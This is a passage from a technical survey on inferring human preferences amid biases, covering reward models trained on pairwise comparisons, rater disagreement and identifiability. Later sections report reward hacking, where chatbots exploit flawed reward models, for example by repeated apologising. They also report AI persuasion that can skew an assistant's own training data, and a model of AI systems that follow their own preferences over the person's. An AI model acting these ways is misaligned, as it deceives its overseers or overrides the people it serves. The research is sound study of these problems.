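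*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) describes a setting in which an observer can recover both a person's preference and some facts about their mistakes. The main example is a doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. The doctor's preference is a single number c between 0 and 1. The loss is c for treating a healthy patient, 1 − c for failing to treat a sick one, and zero for a correct decision.

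If a patient has a probability q of a heart attack, the expected loss is (1 − q)c from treatment and q(1 − c) from sending the patient home. Treatment is better when q is greater than c. An observer can therefore find c from the risk at which the doctor starts to treat. If patients' risks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If every case is obvious, the observer learns nothing about c from any number of decisions.

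Real doctors may overlook some of the evidence. Suppose a doctor treats a patient whose full record implies a 30% risk and sends home a patient whose full record implies 40%. No risk threshold explains both decisions. But a threshold of 30% explains both if the doctor ignored the heart tracings and the rest of the records implied risks of 35% for the first patient and 25% for the second. With enough decisions, the observer may be able to work out both what the doctor ignored and how the doctor weighs the two kinds of mistake.

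Laidlaw and Russell prove that this works under the following conditions:

- The doctor always prefers a correct decision to a wrong one.
- The observer knows how the evidence relates to the correct decision.
- The doctor follows the rule with the lowest expected cost among some family of rules, such as those that use only certain evidence.
- Within each family, raising c can make the best rule stop treating some patients but never start treating others.
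- The doctor sees enough patients whose risk, judged by the evidence the doctor uses, is close to c.

If the observer doesn't know which family of rules the doctor uses, the doctor's rule also must not be much closer to another family's rules at the true value of c than at nearby values. Under these conditions, the number of decisions needed grows with the square of the precision, so halving the error can take about four times as many decisions.

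The first condition rules out the sign-flipped doctor, who wants to make mistakes but fails to. The third removes most of the remaining ambiguity about c. Laidlaw and Russell show that if the observer knows only that the doctor's expected cost is close to the minimum, even unlimited data don't identify c. The result also requires a correct answer that the observer can check, such as whether a patient had a heart attack. No such fact settles whether the canteen customer should have eaten the pizza.

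### Using people's judgements of one another

Separating bias from reward requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply them. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, yet people often agree about when somebody else is making a mistake, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

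A learning system could use these judgements as evidence, but agreement shows only that people share an assumption. People also don't always agree. The 50 people who judged Evans and colleagues' walker were almost evenly divided. Asking the person concerned doesn't settle the matter either, because people's judgements of their own values change with the order of the questions.

Another possibility is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice holds a very strong hand and Bob plays as though his is even stronger. Alice stays in the game. She may want money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because of his confidence. These rewards are exact opposites, but they lead to the same action.

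If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she stayed in when she was likely to win or likely to lose. But we would need to know what the program's variables stood for, and nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain. In an online discussion, Steven Byrnes expected Armstrong to think that even a perfect model of a brain would help only if we also had a function that turned it into beliefs, preferences and biases.

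### Recent attempts to learn both

Recent work has mostly replaced the assumption of a known bias with a narrower assumption about how people learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers a person who is still finding out what they like, such as someone trying different kinds of film. If the observer knows only that the person's average regret eventually shrinks to zero, the observer can do well by guessing that the person's latest choice is the best one, but can't recover how much better it is than the others. If the person instead follows a Boltzmann rule based on estimates that converge to the truth, the observer can also recover the differences between the rewards.

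Apparent bias can also come from using the wrong model of learning. Psychologists often measure how strongly people react to good and bad news, using models in which the strength of each reaction stays constant. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) fitted such a model to unbiased simulated learners who followed Bayes' rule. The fitted model showed stronger reactions to good news and to news that confirmed an earlier choice, two biases that researchers commonly find in people. Bayesian learners react less to each new result as they gain experience, so fitting a model with constant reactions can make them appear biased.

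*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, October 2026) examines whether an observer can detect a biased learner from actions alone. In its model, a user repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail, but sometimes misjudges the result. Suppose the user recognises 90% of successes but also mistakes 30% of failures for successes. Two options that actually succeed 80% and 50% of the time then seem to succeed 78% and 60% of the time. An unbiased user whose options actually succeeded 78% and 60% of the time would behave identically.

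In this example the bias doesn't mislead an observer who only needs to know which option is better, because the order stays the same. But if the user recognised only 30% of successes and mistook 90% of failures for successes, the better option would seem to succeed 42% of the time and the worse one 60%. The user would come to favour the worse option, and the observer would see nothing unusual.

Biechy and colleagues then let the observer intervene. They considered *confirmation bias*, in which a user who is confident in an option tends to see its failures as successes. If the observer makes the option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user gives it up but a biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations, the observer could tell the two types of user apart with good accuracy after 16 rounds of forced choices or 27 rounds of free choices. It is not yet known whether an observer can detect this bias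 without intervening.

The test compares two types of user that the observer has described in advance. A real person might keep choosing a failing option out of habit, or because they like it for some other reason, and the test would classify them as biased. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only within the assumed class of models. They also warn that 16 failures in a row would drive real users away, and that nobody should fabricate outcomes to test them.

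## What is lost when reward models are trained on pairs

Most developers of reward models assume that raters follow the Boltzmann choice rule instead of trying to learn how they choose, and ask them to compare two answers at a time. For the canteen customer, this assumption produces the exact reverse of the ranking that the self-punishment model recovers, and offering only two options at a time hides most of the evidence that the assumption is wrong.

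### Fitting scores to comparisons

Each training example consists of a prompt, the answer that a rater preferred and the answer that the rater rejected. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer y to answer z is

P(y beats z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))),

where r is the reward model's score. The loss on an example is −ln of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's actual choice. If the preferred answer scores 1 point more than the rejected one, this probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 point less, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to make the average loss as small as possible.

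According to Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, chatbot developers usually build a reward model by taking a trained language model and replacing its final layer with one that outputs a single number. Training only the new layer would be ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features, but in practice developers train the whole network.

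If the formula is right, comparisons identify the differences between scores but not the scores themselves. Adding 5 points to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the probability that one answer is chosen over another. This does no harm when developers use the scores to train a chatbot, because the same answers to each prompt still score highest. But the scores can't show whether the best answer to a prompt is good or just better than the others.

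The formula can also be tested on pairs. If A beats B with odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C with odds of 3 to 1, the formula implies that A beats C with odds of 6 to 1.

Passing this test doesn't show that the scores are free of bias. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that raters may prefer a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or favor a confident answer that is wrong. Suppose every rater follows the Boltzmann rule but adds the same bonus for length. The formula then holds exactly, with each score equal to the true reward plus the bonus. Larger menus wouldn't reveal the bonus either, since people who sincerely like long answers would choose the same way.

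### The canteen customer in pairs

Self-punishment violates the formula, but pairs alone don't reveal the whole ranking even to an observer who knows that the customer punishes themselves.

From any pair, the customer takes the better dish unless they have demoted it. The dish at position h in the true preference therefore beats any dish below it with probability

w₀ + w₁ + … + w₍ₕ₋₁₎,

where wᵢ is the probability of demoting i dishes. The opponent makes no difference. In Petralia's example, pizza wins 30% of the time against either of the other dishes, and pasta wins 30% + 10% = 40% of the time against salad.

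An observer who sees only these three win rates can be sure that pizza comes first, because no other dish has the same win rate against both opponents. But the rest of the order could go either way:

| | True preference: pizza, pasta, salad | True preference: pizza, salad, pasta |
|---|---|---|
| Demotes nothing | 30% | 30% |
| Demotes one dish | 10% | 30% |
| Demotes two dishes | 60% | 40% |
| Pizza beats pasta | 30% | 30% |
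| Pizza beats salad | 30% | 30% |
| Pasta beats salad | 40% | 40% |
| Pasta's share of the full menu | 10% | 40% |

Only the last row separates the two explanations, so no number of comparisons could tell them apart without the full menu. About 11 lunches from that menu are enough for the gap between 10% and 40% to reach two standard errors.

The same problem can arise with more dishes. If a person sometimes chooses each dish from the full menu, their choices from pairs determine the order of all but the last two dishes, apart from coincidences among the probabilities. The order of the last two remains ambiguous if the person chooses the worst dish from the full menu at least as often as any dish ranked above the last two. An observer who also considers temptation possible has to add the reverse of each candidate ranking, which leaves four of the six possible rankings of the canteen's dishes.

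Pairwise choices are also insufficient in another model of biased choice. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) describes people whose choices reflect an intuitive and a deliberate system at the same time. According to the paper, an observer can't tell from the choice between x and y which of them the person ranks higher on deliberation. The observer has to see how the odds between x and y change when a third option is added to the menu, and compare this with the changes for the other two pairs. Choices from menus of two and three options are then enough to identify the whole model.

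### How Bradley-Terry reverses the ranking

Now suppose a developer knows nothing about self-punishment and fits the Bradley-Terry formula to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair. At the best fit, each dish's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so the scores rank the dishes by total wins. Salad wins 65% of its comparisons, pasta 55% and pizza 30%.

If we set pizza's score to 0, pasta scores about 0.71 and salad about 0.99, so the reward model ranks salad first, pasta second and pizza last. This reverses the true preference under self-punishment. Any other mix of the three pairs would give the same order.

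The fit looks good despite this. The formula predicts that pizza beats pasta 33% of the time and salad 27%, and that pasta beats salad 43%. Each prediction is within about three percentage points of the true rate. The developer would need about 330 comparisons of each pair before the misfit reached two standard errors. Developers of reward models seldom get such a clear warning, because raters see many different answers and compare few pairs repeatedly.

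With data from the full menu, the developer would still wrongly rank salad first. The choice shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, and the Boltzmann rule ranks the most-chosen option highest. Choices from a menu of three help an observer decide between the rankings a distortion class allows, but only if the observer already knows the right class.

### What independent, identical noise guarantees

The exact shape of the Bradley-Terry formula does not cause the reversal. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) recovers rankings when the noise distribution is unknown. A person repeatedly sees the same list of items, each with a fixed utility plus random noise. The noise is independent across items and has the same distribution for all of them. This distribution must be log-concave, meaning the logarithm of its density never curves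 upwards. Normal, Gumbel, logistic and uniform noise all qualify. Beyond these assumptions, the method requires only an upper limit V on the noise variance.

If the person ranks the whole list each time, the learner splits every ranking into pairs and puts the item that wins more than half the time above the other. If the person names only a winner, the learner orders the items by how often they win. Either way, the learner's ranking counts as accurate if it misorders only items whose utilities are less than ε apart.

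Both methods work because swapping the noise between two items produces an equally likely set of noise values. Whenever the worse item comes top, the swap would put the better one top instead, because the better one would have the noise that was enough for the worse one to win, as well as a higher utility. The better item must therefore come top at least as often as the worse one, from a menu of any size.

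This argument doesn't use log-concavity, which Alovisetti and colleagues need to work out how much data is enough. For example, if two utilities differ by one standard deviation of the noise, the better item wins at least 70% of direct comparisons under any distribution they allow. The number of full rankings required grows with V/ε². With winners alone, the number of observations required grows with V/(pε²), where p is how often the least successful item wins. If that item wins 1% of the time, winners alone require on the order of 100 times as many observations. No method can do better in the worst case, except by logarithmic factors.

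Under these conditions, training on pairs loses no information needed to order the items. Even the method for full rankings first converts each ranking into pairs.

On 70% of days, self-punishment pushes pizza, the customer's true favourite, to the bottom of the ranking. If the disturbances to pizza and salad were symmetric, they would push salad to the bottom and leave pizza on top equally often, but they do not. If the noise were independent and identically distributed across dishes, pizza would win at least half its comparisons, but it wins only 30%.

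An observer can detect this violation by comparing choices from the full menu with choices from pairs. The customer takes pizza three times as often as pasta from the full menu, so if the noise were independent and identically distributed, pizza would have the higher utility. But pasta beats pizza in 70% of direct comparisons, which would imply the opposite. No noise of this kind can explain both facts. The pairs alone give a consistent order (salad, pasta, pizza), so a developer who collects only pairs never sees the contradiction.

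### Tastes that vary together

Noise can also be correlated when nobody is making a mistake. A person who fancies pizza one day probably fancies calzone that day too. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies a *correlated probit model*, in which the utilities of all the items follow a joint normal distribution. Each item has an average utility, and the utilities of any two items can rise and fall together or move in opposite directions.

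Pairwise choices can't identify a random utility model with correlated utilities. The clearest case is when all items have the same average utility, because every item then wins half its comparisons whatever the correlations are. Suppose pizza, calzone and salad have equal averages and equal variances. If their utilities are independent, each is chosen a third of the time when all three are offered. If pizza and calzone have a correlation of 0.8 and salad is independent of both, salad is chosen about 43% of the time and the others about 29% each.

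Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that, for three or more items, infinitely many versions of the model produce any given set of pairwise win rates. A win rate depends on the gap between the two items' average utilities divided by the standard deviation of the difference in utility, so the same rate can come from a small gap between items whose utilities vary together or a large gap between items whose utilities vary separately. With n items, the model has n − 2 more unknowns than there are pairs.

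They also prove that choices from menus of three remove the ambiguity, apart from the zero point and scale of utility, which no choices can reveal. The proof has four steps:

1. Subtract y's share of {x, y, z} from its share of {y, z}. As in Block and Marschak's polynomials, the result is the probability of the ranking x, y, z. This gives the probabilities of all six rankings.
2. Use each pairwise win rate to find the average difference between two utilities, in units of its standard deviation.
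3. Use the probabilities of the rankings to find how strongly these differences correlate. The difference between x and z is the sum of the differences between x and y and between y and z, and this fixes their relative sizes.
4. Combine menus of three that share a pair, so that all the items end up on one scale.

The first step needs choices from the pairs as well as from the menu of three, because the winners from the full menu give only two independent numbers and the model has four unknowns. Complete rankings of three items contain all the information, and the method that Cherapanamjeri and colleagues propose for limited data uses them.

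The amount of data the method needs grows roughly with n²/ε², where ε is the permitted error, and this is provably close to the best possible. But the guarantee also includes a factor of γ⁻²⁴, where γ is a lower limit on the probability of any ranking of any three items. Halving γ therefore makes the guarantee require about 17 million times as much data. The guarantee establishes that the method eventually works, but gives no useful estimate of how many rankings to collect.

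In the experiments, each model took a person's ranking of four items as input and predicted that person's choice between two other items. The table shows the median share of correct predictions. The logit model is the Luce rule with one set of values for everyone.

| Data | Logit | Probit trained on pairs | Probit trained on menus of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated: equal averages, covariances of +1 or −1 | 50% | 50% | 79% |
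| Simulated: equal averages, random covariances | 50% | 51% | 67% |
| Simulated: random averages, covariances of +1 or −1 | 79% | 95% | 95% |
| Netflix films with at least 150,000 ratings | 61% | 56% | 61% |
| Sushi that every participant ranked | 66% | 65% | 68% |

When the simulated averages were equal, training on pairs was useless, as the theory predicts. When they differed, training on pairs sometimes worked as well as training on menus of three, so a model can make good predictions even if pairs don't fully identify it.

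On the real data, training on menus of three improved the probit model, but it still did little or no better than the much simpler logit. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute this to large differences between the averages, which let a model predict most choices without information about the individual. The probit trained on pairs did worse than the logit on Netflix. In simulations with no correlations, training on pairs had also produced spurious ones.

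Correlations mattered more for choosing a menu. When the task was to choose the two kinds of sushi that would please people most, the logit model picked fatty tuna and ordinary tuna. The probit model trained on menus of three picked ordinary tuna and sea urchin, which divides opinion but appeals to many people who don't care for tuna. This menu included more people's favourites.

Even this richer model would not reveal that the canteen customer likes pizza best. In any correlated probit model, one item beats another more than half the time exactly when its average utility is higher. A version that reproduced the customer's win rates would therefore give salad the highest average utility and pizza the lowest. The correlations describe how tastes vary, but the model cannot represent a true preference that the person systematically acts against.

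### Raters who disagree

Developers usually combine comparisons from many raters and discard the record of who made them. The reward model is then trained to match the *pooled win probability*, which *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) defines as the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other, averaged over all raters. A single set of scores has to fit these averages even if the raters want different things.

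Suppose that 60% of raters value answer A 2 points more than answer B, and the other 40% value B 5 points more than A. If each rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula, the pooled probability that A wins is 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.007, or about 53%. The reward model gives A a slightly higher score, although raters value B 0.8 points more on average. A population in which everyone preferred A by an eighth of a point would produce the same pooled comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that, for this reason, nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons.

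The same work examines direct preference optimization, a method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. When raters differ, it favours answers with a high *Borda count*, which is based on how often an answer beats the others. Similar conclusions apply to reward models. The result can depend on which other answers the raters see. Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A. A beats B 55% of the time, and beats C equally often. But B always beats C, so B wins 72.5% of its comparisons overall and A only 55%. Adding C to the data moves B into first place, even though no rater likes C best.

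A split among raters may not reflect a difference in taste. If A wins 60% of the time, 60% of raters may firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B. Or 20% may prefer A while the other 80% see no difference and pick at random because they can't mark a tie. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that anonymous two-way labels determine the overall preference but can't distinguish lasting disagreement from ties hidden by a forced choice.

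Several groups have proposed collecting more information from each rater. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) summarises work by Chidambaram and colleagues, who recommend three-way feedback when raters belong to unknown groups with different preferences. According to the paper, two-way labels mix the groups' preferences in ways that nobody can undo without further structure. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a stronger claim by Qin and colleagues, that identifying the distribution of preferences requires rankings of three or more answers.

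Such rankings may be necessary, but ranking three answers at a time is not always sufficient. In Fishburn's example with four alternatives, two different mixtures of rankings give the same choice frequencies on every menu. They also give the same frequencies for every ranking of three, because removing any one alternative makes the two mixtures identical. If each rater ranked all four alternatives, the observer could see the mixture directly.

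*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) also uses the time raters take to choose. It assumes that a rater gathers evidence until it clearly favours one answer, so stronger preferences tend to produce faster decisions. Under this model, response times allow an unbiased estimate of the average reward from anonymous comparisons. In the earlier example, the 40% who strongly prefer B would reveal the strength of their preference by answering quickly. The method depends on this link between speed and strength, which could fail if, say, raters quickly choose whichever answer is longer.

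Keeping the raters' identities also helps. *PEBS* (2026) points out that pooling produces a model of an average rater who need not resemble any real one, partly because raters use a scale from 0 to 100 in different ways. It estimates a correction for each rater and pulls it towards what is typical of the group, so that a few odd ratings don't have too much influence. This works only if each rater's habits are reasonably stable. Because the corrections are for differences from the group, they can't remove a bias that the whole group shares, such as a preference for longer responses.

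### When a menu of three becomes a pair

Reward models are still usually trained on pairs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that pairs are simple to collect and fit naturally into models of choice probabilities. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes the standard input as a prompt with two answers and a label for the better one, and notes that the label often comes from another language model.

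Some researchers collect longer rankings. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) trains a reward model on rankings of three, four or five items, which contain three, six and ten pairwise comparisons. A model that processes images and text produces each ranking in a single request. But the training uses the Plackett-Luce formula, which applies the Luce rule to the choice of the best item, then the best of the rest, and so on. The formula assumes independent Gumbel noise, so a reward model fitted with it can't represent the correlations that the rankings contain.

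Larger menus are also common at an earlier stage of data collection. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) describes a widespread procedure in which developers generate several answers to a prompt and a judge picks the best. The developers then train on a pair made up of the winner and either the worst answer or a random one from the rest, leaving out the other answers.

This conversion can remove the evidence that the Bradley-Terry formula is wrong. Suppose the canteen customer chooses from the full menu 200 times, taking salad 120 times, pizza 60 times and pasta 20 times. If we pair each winner with a random loser, we expect these results:

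| Pair | Wins for the first dish | Wins for the second dish |
|---|---|---|
| Salad and pizza | 60 | 30 |
| Salad and pasta | 60 | 10 |
| Pizza and pasta | 30 | 10 |

The odds are 2 to 1, 6 to 1 and 3 to 1, which fit the formula perfectly because 2 × 3 = 6. The odds would fit for any customer choosing repeatedly from one menu, however strange the choices. In the converted data, the odds between two dishes always equal the ratio of how often each was chosen from the full menu, and these ratios multiply as the formula requires.

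In the converted data, pizza also beats pasta 75% of the time, but it wins only 30% of the time when the customer chooses between just those two dishes. In a dataset that combined both sources without recording the original menus, pizza's win rate over pasta could fall anywhere between 30% and 75%, depending on how many comparisons came from each source.

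## When the distortion changes with the situation or with training

A developer who pools comparisons from several sources assumes that one choice rule produced them all. Petralia makes a similar assumption in the self-punishment model. The canteen customer may be strict on some days and lax on others, but the probability of each degree of strictness must be the same whatever the canteen serves. Without this restriction, the model could explain any choices.

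### Why fixed probabilities matter

If the probabilities of the distortions can differ freely from menu to menu, choices reveal nothing about the true preference, because any ranking can explain any table of choice frequencies. Let the ranking be x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. A person who demotes the top j − 1 items puts xⱼ first and so picks it from any menu that contains it. For each menu A, give this distortion a probability of P(xⱼ, A), the observed frequency of choosing xⱼ from A. This is zero if xⱼ isn't on the menu. These probabilities sum to 1, and the model predicts exactly the observed frequency of every item in A.

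The proof uses only the fact that each item comes first in one of the distortions, which is true of both self-punishment and temptation. If the probabilities depend on the menu, both models can even explain decoy effects, which no fixed mixture of rankings fits. Petralia (2024) notes in *Harmful choices*, an early version of the self-punishment paper, that the model also has "no empirical power" for people who choose without randomness.

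A narrower distortion class, such as the one in Rubinstein and Salant's example of the three parties, can still rule out some preferences.

In the canteen, a small change in the probabilities is enough to reverse the inferred ranking. Suppose the true preference is salad, pasta, pizza, and the customer demotes nothing 60% of the time, salad alone 10%, and both salad and pasta 30%. This predicts the right frequencies for the full menu and for two of the three pairs. The only error is when the pasta runs out, where it predicts that the customer takes salad 60% of the time instead of the actual 70%. If the customer demotes anything on only 30% of days, instead of 40%, when there is no pasta, this ranking fits perfectly, although it is the opposite of the one that fixed probabilities imply.

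Changes over time do less harm. Suppose the customer is stricter in January than in June, but the canteen picks each day's menu at random. On average, the customer is then equally strict at every menu, and the frequencies for the whole year are those of a person whose probabilities never change, so the algorithm still recovers the ranking. It can fail if the distortion changes along with the menu, for example if the choices between pizza and pasta all come from January and the rest from June.

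### Changing how people answer

Developers can alter the choice rule of the people who supply their data. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) did this deliberately in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught people the rewards in a simple driving game (−1 for each move, +1 for a coin and +50 for reaching the goal), then had them compare pairs of short paths.

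A person comparing two paths might prefer the one with the higher total reward, as most learning systems assume. Or they might prefer the one with better decisions, measured by how much reward each move gives up compared with the best move available. Suppose one path collects two coins in three moves away from the goal, and another goes three moves straight towards it. The first has the higher total reward (−1 against −3), but the second shows better decisions because it leaves the vehicle six squares closer to the goal than the first does.

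The researchers tried to move people towards one rule or the other by displaying the relevant number, training them to work it out, or changing only the question. A control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The alternative questions were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards total reward | Shift towards decision quality |
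|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 39–43 | Significant | Significant |
| Training | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Training, then judging a different game | 10 | Significant | None |
| Changing the question | 9 | Small but significant | Small, not significant |

Each group had nine or ten people, and the tests compared individual answers rather than people, so a few unusual participants may have influenced the results. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that working out decision quality and then learning a new game tired people out.

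In most of the experiments, a system that assumed the intended rule found a nearly optimal policy more often when it learned from people who had received these interventions. But training people to add up rewards in the original game made the learned rewards worse, even though their answers fitted the assumed rule better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to an identification problem with the total-reward rule.

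The results also show that the choice rule depends on the question asked and isn't fixed for each person. Everyone had learned the same rewards, so a different question changed how people turned those rewards into answers. The effect of a question is also hard to predict. In a version of the game with random outcomes, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider where each path led, but its only significant effect was to move them towards judging the decisions.

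A developer who records which question each rater answered can fit a separate rule for each question, so this finding only complicates the analysis. The two kinds of answer may even complement each other. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that raters who judge outcomes show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while raters who judge decisions show that buying the ticket was a mistake. But the assumption of a fixed rule fails if the question varies with the material. If one team asks which computer program works better and another asks which essay people prefer, the developer can't separate the effect of the question from the effect of the material.

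Small differences in wording may change people's answers even without any intervention. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives an example in which two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems meant nearly the same thing but received harm ratings of 100 and 0. This striking illustration doesn't show how common such reversals are. Where they occur, a change of wording acts like a change in the menu of options, and a model with a fixed distortion class may treat the effect of the wording as a preference.

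### Systems that influence the choices they learn from

An assistant that talks to people can change the choices it later learns from. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used four experiments with 6,923 people to measure how large such changes can be. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again.

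In the first two experiments, AI systems raised agreement by an average of 13.9 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points, or 9.7 after coaching. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to a charity. A conversation with an AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a professional fundraiser.

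Among people who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the AI systems' effect on agreement had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If a user's agreement with a policy starts at 40, an assistant would record about 53 if it asked right after such a conversation, but about 42 if it asked months later.

People may change their minds because they have learned something relevant, so a change isn't necessarily a distortion. In these experiments, though, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people were largely unable to tell them apart. An observer who sees only the ratings can't tell whether people became better informed or were misled.

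An assistant usually talks about the options it offers, so persuasion can violate the assumption of a fixed distortion class. Showing the menus in random order doesn't help if each menu comes with its own arguments. If the assistant wrongly infers that a user prefers one option and argues for it, the user may choose it, and recording that choice will make the assistant more confident in its error. A developer could measure this effect by having some users choose before they talk to the assistant, much as Hackenburg and colleagues used a control group. Their AI systems were instructed to persuade and did not learn from the answers, so the experiments show that an assistant could distort its own data, but not how often assistants do so.

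### How optimisation changes the menu

Training a chatbot against a reward model changes which answers are available to compare, even if the raters' choice rule stays the same. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the chatbot's original behaviour. If π₀(y) is the original probability of answer y, r(y) is its score and λ is the strength of the penalty, the best possible policy gives y a probability proportional to

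π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ).

*CriticHack* (2026) uses this formula to predict which outcomes optimisation will amplify. For example, suppose all answers are equally good, but the reward model scores one answer in 1,000 five points too high. Its average error on the original answers is only 0.005 points. After optimisation, the overrated answers are much more common:

| Penalty λ | Share of overrated answers |
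|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 96% |

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a more general result about the gap between a model trained on the true reward and one trained on an imperfect substitute. It finds that the substitute's influence grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. A reward model can therefore predict its original comparisons accurately and still be a poor guide for training. Liu and colleagues note that the optimised chatbot may produce answers that were rare or absent in the original data.

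*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The chatbot kept apologising because this raised its score, and the training collapsed. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar failure in which the score came from a list of criteria rather than a learned reward model. On medical questions, performance on a separate test peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then fell, while the score used for training kept rising to 72%.

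Such experiments need an independent measure of quality. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used one reward model as a stand-in for the true preference and trained a second on its labels for 20,000 pairs. During optimisation, the second model's scores kept rising, but in several runs the first model's scores peaked and then levelled off or fell.

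This divergence doesn't always happen. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a language model judged how likely another model's answers were to be correct. The researchers checked 25,600 answers against a key that the judge never saw. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true accuracy, so the model being trained had not found answers that the judge overrated. However, these questions had correct answers, and a longer run might have exposed weaknesses.

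This kind of optimisation makes it harder to learn from comparisons, but it doesn't violate the assumption that the choice rule is fixed. Developers can ask raters to compare the new answers, then retrain the reward model on those comparisons. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows the divergence, but each round helps less than the one before.

New comparisons can't correct a bias that the raters share, such as a bonus for long answers. Optimisation magnifies this bias. If the bonus is one point and λ is 0.5, the odds of a long answer over an equally good short one rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

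### When an AI makes the choices

People also delegate choices to AI systems, which may not follow their preferences. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, asks whether an observer can tell from an AI's choices how far it follows the person it works for. In the *Luce Alignment Model*, the probability that the AI chooses x from menu A is

P(x, A) = α · u(x)/Σ u(y) + (1 − α) · v(x)/Σ v(y),

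where the sums run over every y in A. The positive numbers u describe the person's preferences and v describe the AI's own. The AI follows the person with probability α, which Suleymanov calls *compliance*, and otherwise follows its own preferences. *Alignment* is the similarity between u and v.

If the observer also sees the person's choices, these numbers are usually recoverable. In one of Suleymanov's examples, the two make the following choices:

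| Menu | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| {x, y, z} | x 1/2, y 1/3, z 1/6 | x 1/3, y 1/3, z 1/3 |
| {x, y} | x 3/5, y 2/5 | x 7/15, y 8/15 |

The AI seems indifferent when it chooses from the full menu. If it followed a single Luce rule, it would also choose x and y equally often from the pair, but it chooses y slightly more often.

To find α, let S be the full menu and T the pair. For any two tables of choice frequencies P and Q, define

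D(P, Q) = P(x, S)·Q(y, T) − P(y, S)·Q(x, T).

This is zero when P has the same odds between x and y in S as Q has in T. Write H for the person's table and M for the AI's. Then

α = D(M, M) / [D(M, H) + D(H, M)].

Here the numerator is 1/45 and the denominator is 2/45, so α is 1/2. The formula works because M is a mixture of H and N, where N is the choices the AI would make on its own. Both H and N follow the Luce rule, so D(H, H) and D(N, N) are zero. The numerator is therefore α(1 − α) times the sum D(H, N) + D(N, H), and the denominator is (1 − α) times the same sum, so their ratio is α.

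The observer can now subtract the person's half of the mixture and find that the AI on its own would choose x, y and z from the full menu with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Its preferences are the reverse of the person's, although its choices from the full menu looked neutral.

If the AI always chooses as the person does, the observer can't tell whether it shares the person's preferences or only complies with them. If compliance later falls, an AI with the same preferences would keep making the same choices, but one with opposite preferences could do great harm.

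When the observer sees only the AI's choices, swapping u with v and α with 1 − α never changes the predictions. Suleymanov proves that, with at least four options, the observer can nearly always recover everything else as long as the AI's choices violate the Luce rule. In an example with four options, the observer learns that the AI follows one ranking 75% of the time and the opposite ranking 25% of the time, but can't tell whether it is mostly obeying a person who likes the fourth option best or mostly ignoring a person who likes it least.

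This is enough to measure how much the AI and the person disagree, but not to correct the AI's choices. No amount of data can rule out the swapped explanation, just as none can rule out the sign-flipped planner. Assuming that the AI complies more than half the time would decide between the two explanations, but it would pick the wrong one if the AI mostly disobeys.

The results also depend on α being the same for every menu. Suppose α can vary and the observer sees only choices from pairs. If the person and the AI have opposite and very strong preferences, the AI almost always chooses one item when it complies and the other when it doesn't. A suitable α for each pair can then produce any choice frequencies strictly between 0 and 1, whichever ranking the observer attributes to the person. As in the self-punishment model, when the probabilities can change with the menu, the observer learns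 nothing about the person's preference from the choices.

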